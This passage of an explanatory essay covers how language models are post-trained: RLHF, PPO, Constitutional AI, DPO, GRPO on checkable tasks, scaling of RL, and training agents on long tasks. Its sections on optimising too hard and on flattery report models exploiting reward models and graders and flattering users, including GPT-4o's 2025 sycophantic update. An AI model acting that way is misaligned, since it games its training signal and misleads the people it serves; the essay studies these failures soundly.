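J is the expected reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for prompt x, and R is the reward for that answer. The baseline b is an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on this prompt. If b is 2, the update makes an answer that scores 3 more probable and an answer that scores 1 less probable. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, this is close to the pretraining update. But here the model wrote the text itself, and the reward relative to the baseline determines the size and direction of the update. The method is crude because it credits every token in a good answer, including the bad ones, but these errors tend to average out over many answers.

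OpenAI used a version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also keeps the policy from changing too much in a single step. But many small steps can still take the model a long way from where it started, so the full objective includes a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before RL, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the answers the new model writes. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to give some answer, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 that answer loses 0.3 points of reward. Stiennon's group used this penalty to stop the model from settling on one stock answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

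The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, an answer that earns one point more reward than a rival becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before training. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The starting model matters so much because training multiplies its probabilities. An answer that it would almost never give needs an enormous reward to become common.

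### From summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues applied the full procedure to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. In 61 percent of cases, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 percentage points. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of paid labour, and the researchers couldn't afford to test whether the same effort spent on writing better examples would have worked as well.

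Ouyang's group then extended the method from one task to nearly anything customers asked for. People preferred answers from the group's 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

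The comparison shows that people found the small model more useful for their requests than the large one, but it doesn't show that the small model knew more or could reason better. On a test of truthfulness, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The preference seems reliable, because contractors who had supplied no training data shared it and it held on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

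Some of the new behaviour extended beyond what the contractors had rewarded. More than 96 percent of the training data was in English, but InstructGPT could follow instructions in French, sometimes replying in English. It also got better at answering questions about code. The evidence for this is selected examples, not measurements, but a general assistant needs this kind of generalisation because nobody can give feedback on every task.

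Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, so OpenAI described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That inference is reasonable for so little training, but it may not hold for later systems, which developers have trained with far more RL. The process also made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect OpenAI called an alignment tax. Mixing some pretraining updates into the RL stage removed most of the loss.

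### Replacing the human judges, or the reward model

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and developers need new ones whenever they change their minds about what a good answer is. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of them with judgements by a language model. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The method has two stages:

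1. A model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
2. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges which of them fits a principle better. These judgements train the reward model, and RL continues as before.

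Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant using 182,831 AI judgements about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People rated it as less harmful than an assistant trained on human judgements of harm, and it hardly ever gave evasive replies. The method removes the need for most human labelling of harm, and developers can change the goal by editing a page of text. People still judged helpfulness and chose the principles, which the researchers admitted they did in a fairly ad hoc way.

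Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed a different part of the machinery. They began with the exact solution above and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is practically impossible to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the preference formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that depends only on the language model and on the comparisons:

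−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Minimising this loss makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting model, and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at summarising and at answering single questions. In its basic form, however, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the model gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it starts to give as it changes.

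Developers still use all of these methods, often together. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 (2025) with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RL on checkable tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists human feedback and Constitutional AI. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, revised June 2026) concludes that RL from human feedback remains the dominant method for making models behave as people want, while checkable rewards do more for reasoning. The leading companies publish too little to show how much each method contributes to their best models.

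### Optimising too hard

A reward model only approximates what people want, and RL trains the model to exploit its errors. In 2017, Christiano's group found that when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. Stiennon's group asked people to judge summaries from models trained to different degrees against the reward model. Quality rose at first and then fell, and under the strongest training the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

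Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Asking people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people, and its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a language model then trained against the smaller ones. The true reward followed the formula

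R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward rises at first, peaks when log d = a/b − 1, and is back to its starting level when log d = a/b. Meanwhile the score from the smaller reward model goes on rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think that training was going well.

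Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size was hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, the divergence penalty only slowed training down in this experiment. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping early would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

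DPO has the same problem, even though it drops the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. It is less clear how the effect depends on the number of comparisons. Gao's group varied that number but did not find an explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

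### Flattery

Better reward models can't fix every problem of this kind, because sometimes the reward model correctly predicts what people prefer and the preference itself causes the problem. Ouyang's group told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When a prompt asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The group suspected that the reward model had learned the contractors' preference for hedging.

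Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the more serious case. People tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over a correct one. Even a reward model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would therefore sometimes reward flattery.

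OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and endorsed users' anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in a post-mortem that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version had done well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

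OpenAI has since added such tests and said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release. In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward. OpenAI reports that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. This is real progress, but the score is another approximation, and training too hard on it might teach a model to sound blunt without making it more accurate. Commercial pressure can also work against reducing sycophancy. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that it was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back and promised to make the new one warmer.

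Raters' approval becomes a less reliable measure of quality as tasks get longer and harder. A rater can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute, but few could say which of two legal analyses contains a subtle mistake, and they may well choose the one that sounds more confident. Stiennon's group anticipated this problem in 2020 and suggested training models to help people evaluate. Bai's group used AI judges for the same purpose, but these can help only if they notice errors that people miss. For mathematics and much of programming, developers can more simply have software check the result.

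## How does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teach models to reason?

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model because software can check the model's work. It can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a sorting program the model wrote and check that the list comes out sorted. Flattery and a confident tone don't affect the result. Researchers call training on such checks RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and since 2024 developers have used it to train models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

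The reward depends mainly on the final result. Nobody grades the reasoning that leads to it, and in the purest version of the method, nobody shows the model examples of good reasoning either. When the model reaches a right answer, training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it wrote along the way.

### One round of training

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure. One round goes as follows:

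1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same question. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per round.
2. Software gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Software turns each reward r into an advantage A, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

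4. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then writes the next batch.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer.

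GRPO uses the policy-gradient update from the previous section, with the group's mean reward as the baseline. It computes this baseline from attempts that the model has to write anyway, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses to estimate one. Clipping limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty discourages divergence from a reference model, as in RL from human feedback. But DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 rounds, so the model could change a lot over the whole run.

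If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the computation used on that group. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues call such groups degenerate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). They are common on hard problems. At a success rate of 1 percent, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct attempt. Developers therefore need problems that the current model finds hard but can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves.

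### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model of this type, in September 2024. According to a summary by Gholipour and colleagues, o1 improved systematically with more RL and with more computation while answering. OpenAI did not publish most of its method, so DeepSeek's account from the following year is much more informative.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit the model. In a short prompt template, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

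The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. The final figure is from the version published in *Nature*; the original preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, gave 71.0 percent. Both report 86.7 percent when the model's most common answer from several attempts is scored.

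R1-Zero's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. GRPO may explain this, because it gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit. If the model makes a mistake but catches it and goes on to reach the right answer, training reinforces the catch along with everything else in the attempt. The model didn't have to invent self-correction, because the base model had already learned to predict it from the many examples on the web of people catching their own mistakes.

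But R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model had trouble with writing and open-ended questions. To train R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL on checkable tasks. It next fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with another round of RL that also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, so R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability.

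### Why longer reasoning helps

A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next one. A model that must answer "17 × 23 =" immediately has to do the whole multiplication within those layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, it only has to read back both results and add them. The written text serves as working memory, and each extra token adds another pass through the network.

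Computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute. How much it helps depends on how well the model uses the extra tokens. A base model has seen few good examples of long reasoning, because published solutions usually leave out the author's false starts. RL lets the model practice long reasoning. In its training run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 rounds, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

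Developers can also use test-time compute for separate attempts at a task. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), independent attempts gain exactly 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, for every tenfold increase in computation. This is because if one person draws ten attempts from a model and another draws one from the same model, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to be among the ten, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. If an agent gains less than that from working ten times as long, its user would do better to start it afresh ten times and keep the best result. This assumes that someone can tell which result is best, which is easy with a test suite but much harder with a business plan.

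More thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned and can't work out, and it can waste tokens. Guo and colleagues report that R1 uses fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones but still sometimes overthinks simple questions.

### How the gains grow with computation

Pretraining had scaling laws by 2020. RL on language models had nothing comparable until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that train these models.) They trained mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and fitted an S-shaped curve:

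R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the computation used for RL. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, roughly the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 80 percent of its eventual gain at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times C_mid.

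The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the actual results followed it closely. They also found that training recipes have different ceilings, and that a recipe that leads early on can end up behind. Some of these differences had mundane causes. In one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

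The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model trained repeatedly on one collection of about 53,000 problems. It rose when the researchers allowed longer reasoning or used a bigger model, and a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL computation. The curves therefore show roughly where a particular run will level off, but they can't show where RL in general will, since developers can change the model and the problems.

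Plateaus are also hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation to the first 200 rounds of two runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. When they continued the runs to round 350, nearly doubling the computation, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code began to flatten as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. This matters because Khatri's group had fitted its curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems.

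Some environments may not have a simple scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) looked at Craftax, a survival game used to test RL agents. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best achievable result for a given amount of computation did not follow a single straight line on a logarithmic plot throughout training. The paper therefore argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments. This caution may matter for office work, most of which, like Craftax, is very different from a mathematics contest.

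Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern.

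This supports Pachocki's view that a lower loss leads to better reasoning, at least for models far smaller than OpenAI's. Some of the computation should still go to RL. For the chess network with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at larger ones.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord has made an argument about information that suggests RL is a very expensive way to learn. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and it carries less if the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

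H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives the model an average of 1 bit of information when its success rate is 50 percent, but only about 0.08 bits when the rate is 1 percent, because failure was almost certain anyway. The model may have written 10,000 tokens to get that result. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A model with GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code receives about 1.3 bits per token, or about 13,000 bits from a 10,000-token text.

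The attempts are also slow to produce because the model writes them one token at a time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which writing attempts took from about 70 percent to over 90 percent of each training round, though it took 49 to 58 percent in their own tests.

The argument is right about the number of bits, but some bits are more useful than others. Many of the 13,000 bits concern details such as a programmer's choice of variable names, while the single bit from RL concerns whether the answer was right. The AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose fivefold in training with relatively few bits of this kind. The model trained for 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts, about 5.3 million in all, so its pass-or-fail rewards could have carried at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte, which is less than many photographs.

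So little information is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics from scratch. It could easily have been enough to identify which of the model's existing habits lead to right answers, since choosing one of eight equally likely approaches takes only three bits. Ord's argument therefore implies a limit on how much entirely new knowledge pass-or-fail rewards can add per attempt. That limit becomes a more serious obstacle as tasks get longer and successes rarer, but it is less of one if the model already has most of what it needs.

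### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

From InstructGPT in 2022 to Pachocki's essay in 2026, OpenAI has tended to say that reinforcement learning (RL) draws out ability the model already has. If this is right, pretraining mostly sets a reasoning model's limits. RL can create new ability in other settings, as AlphaGo Zero showed. The dispute is about whether it does so in language models at the scale developers have tried.

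Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

One way to test whether reinforcement learning (RL) adds ability is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it can solve a problem at all, it should succeed at least once. For example, a model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model doesn't solve even with that many attempts.

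RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve one half the time and the other 2 percent of the time, which gives it a pass@1 of 26 percent and a pass@100 of about 93 percent. If after RL it solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45 percent but its pass@100 falls to 50 percent.

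According to Shen and colleagues, Yue's group found in 2025 that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both were given many attempts at each problem (a large k), and concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers.

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA replied that the usual training runs were too short. In their first experiment with prolonged training, called ProRL, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 rounds. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model developed new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* (2025) reports further gains after more than 3,000 rounds in five subject areas, compared with a few hundred rounds in one area for a conventional run. But the model was very small by current standards, and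 a small model has more left to learn. NVIDIA also sells the chips that longer runs would need.

Experiments in 2026 found both effects. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, then measured the share of test problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) and within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). Usually, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue's group would expect. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Large gains in pass@1024 tended to appear where the base model had done badly. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

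They also compared the strategies the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts per question. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its attempts used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. On one programming problem, for example, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model usually used binary search, a much faster method. This is suggestive, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 44 percent of the time.

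Cheng's group proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model picks each strategy from a fixed list. A rise in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability. For large k, pass@k depends mostly on problems where the chance of success on each attempt is around 1/k. Training that makes a rare strategy somewhat more common makes the model more likely to solve these problems within k attempts, and training that suppresses the strategy makes it less likely to.

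Shen and colleagues examined how RL affected individual moves in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out some correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat for the larger networks, and more pretraining often raised it more than the same amount of RL did.

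Pass@k is a flawed measure of what a base model can do, because a right answer may come from wrong reasoning. On the AIME, guessing numbers from 0 to 999 at random would produce the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. Cheng's group cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison between base and trained models can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

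My reading of the evidence would be too generous to either side if it treated the two possibilities as exclusive.

In training runs of ordinary length, most of the improvement looks like better selection among things the base model could already do, with some real gains on problems where it almost always failed. For someone who wants an assistant, the distinction between better selection and new abilities matters less than it seems. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will complete the job about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises each step to 99 percent, the model will complete the job 61 percent of the time, even though it could already do every step before RL.

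### Beyond tasks that software can check

Most professional work has no answer key. RL on checkable tasks could still help models do this work if the skills they learn carry over, or if developers find a way to score the work itself.

DeepSeek's intermediate models give some evidence about whether gains from training on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. The table shows scores before and after the reasoning-focused stage of RL, and for the finished R1. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

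| Test | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks helped DeepSeek's model answer exam questions well outside mathematics, but it barely improved its answers to open-ended requests, and its Arena-Hard score fell. Scores on open-ended requests rose after DeepSeek added ordinary writing to the training data and used reward models for helpfulness.

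How well training carries over to other tasks also varies between models. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems improved Qwen's programming but not its general performance. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions generally harmed other skills more than RL did, probably because it pushes the model towards one teacher's way of working. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results were mixed because training on mathematics favours certain strategies, which help on tasks that need them and hurt on tasks that need different ones. A developer who wants broad ability therefore can't rely on mathematics alone and has to train on a broad range of tasks.

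Developers can score work that has no single right answer by writing a rubric, a list of grading criteria. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 4 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and software adds up the points. An answer that recommends urgent care and a drug but asks no questions would earn 1 point out of 8. GRPO can use that score just as it uses a pass or fail.

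Rubrics resemble the written principles of Constitutional AI, except that each question can have its own rubric. They give partial credit, so fewer groups end up with identical rewards, and a list of ten yes-or-no criteria carries up to ten bits instead of one. But someone has to write good criteria, and if the criteria leave out something important, an answer can satisfy all of them and still be poor. The grader is also a model, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

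Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against an answer key for more than 10,000 rounds. With R1, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because longer training led the model to exploit them. They expect RL to surpass people on any task with a reliable checker, which is a bold forecast, since a checker is no use if the model never succeeds. They consider it an open problem to scale RL on tasks without a reliable checker.

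In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert doubts that ever harder checkable tasks are the way forward and sees a clearer path in returning to human preferences. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI trained it on tasks that required a browser and programming tools, but the quality of a report is still largely a matter of human judgement. Lambert infers that reinforcement learning made the model more dependable at the separate tasks involved in writing a report, and that the rest of its performance came from prompting and longer running times.

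## How are models trained to carry out long tasks?

A model can answer a mathematics question by reasoning for a while and then replying, but to fix a bug in a large program it has to act, look at the result and act again, sometimes hundreds of times. Developers train models for this work with much the same RL as for mathematics. But the attempts are far longer, the model needs a copy of the working environment to practise in, and it is hard to tell from one pass or fail at the end which actions led to the result.

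### One bug from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of each month. A programmer gives an agent a copy of the shop's code and asks it to fix the bug. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. The job might go like this:

1. The harness passes the model a text that contains the request and a description of the tools. The model writes a command to search the code for "monthly report". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text.
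2. The model asks for the relevant file, reads it and writes a plan. The report seems to stop counting at the start of the last day, so the model will write a test that exposes the error and then change the date comparison.
3. The model writes the test and the change, and the harness saves both and runs all the shop's tests.
4. The new test passes, but a test of the annual report now fails. The annual report uses the same function and has begun to count some orders twice.
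5. The model works out the cause, moves the change to a better place and asks for another run. Everything passes.
6. The model writes a closing message with no command in it, and the harness ends the loop.

The model only produces text, extending one long document as the task proceeds. It can't open a file or run a test itself. The harness carries out the commands, blocks any that the user hasn't permitted, limits the number of steps, and determines how much of the earlier text the model receives.

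The design of the harness affects both speed and success. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab in Hong Kong tested agents on 108 desktop jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5 percent of the jobs in an average of 190 turns when the harness allowed one action per turn, and 20.6 percent in 103 turns when it allowed several. The difference in completion is only about two jobs, so the saving in turns is the firmer result. Harnesses also differ in the tools they offer. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness for the same benchmark that combines mouse and keyboard actions with a command line.

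Agents are weakest at the fifth step of the example, where the model notices and repairs its mistake. In Yuan's analysis, every model spent less than 7 percent of its activity on recovery and repair. The agents could click and type well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check.

### What an environment contains

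An RL environment needs a task, a set of tools, a scorer and a starting state that software can restore exactly. For the shop's bug, the starting state is the code as it stood before the repair, and the scorer is a set of tests that the agent doesn't see. Each attempt gets its own copy of the starting state, so nothing an agent breaks in one attempt affects another.

Training environments for office work take more effort to build. OSWorld 2.0 is a set of test environments, but a training environment would need the same parts. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive during the work and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user, which answers only from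 facts the task's designers gave it.

The designers built working imitations of 31 websites so that every attempt would start from the same messages and balances. The scorer compares the computer's final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Software checks most of these. A language model judges others, such as whether an email suits its context, and those account for 11.5 percent of the total score. Trained annotators produced about 90 percent of the tasks by hand. The designers also asked a language model to propose tasks, but these tended to have unrealistic files, shallow workflows and scoring loopholes.

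Companies now buy environments on a large scale. For *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers. Rane said RL made up more than half of Scale's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He also saw "fundamental limitations" in how far the resulting skills carry over to new situations, which is notable because his company sells the environments.

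### Which of 300 actions earned the reward?

GRPO gives every token in an attempt equal credit, so one late mistake can lower the credit for all the good actions before it. If an agent does 250 things well and then deletes the wrong file, training will make all 250 less likely. The same early actions may precede a success in another attempt, and training will then make them more likely again.

Successes also become rarer as tasks get longer, so more groups of attempts contain none, and the model learns nothing from them. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and makes 16 attempts per group, the share of groups with no successes rises from 28 percent for a 50-step task to 91 percent for a 100-step task.

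Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured both effects in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as finding food, heating it and putting it on a table. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and it succeeded on 76.7 percent of chores that need at most four actions and 53.5 percent of those that need more than seven. During training, between 39 and 47 percent of its attempts completed part of the chore but then failed and received no reward. At the worst point, over 40 percent of the actions it repeated from identical situations received credit in one attempt and blame in another.

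Their method, BEACON, uses milestones, which are changes the game itself reports, such as "the agent has picked up the potato". It cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones and gives the action at time t in a completed segment the reward

rₜ = R · γ^(t_k − t)

where R is the value of a milestone, t_k is the time at which the agent reached it, and γ is 0.95. The action that reaches the milestone earns the full R, and an action ten steps earlier earns 0.60R. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. The method then compares each action's reward with the average reward per action in the same segment, counting only attempts that reached the same milestone. An agent that picked up the potato efficiently therefore gets credit for it even if it later burns the potato. The final advantage is the sum of this comparison and the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

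With BEACON, the same small model succeeded on 92.9 percent of the long chores. Its average success rate across all lengths was 91.4 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for GRPO and 43 percent for a model trained only to imitate perfect solutions. By the paper's measure, the share of attempts that provided a useful training signal was 23.7 percent with GRPO and 82.0 percent with BEACON. The GRPO figure is probably too low, because GRPO also learns from failed attempts when another attempt in the group succeeds. By another measure in the paper, nearly half of GRPO's samples still provided some signal late in training.

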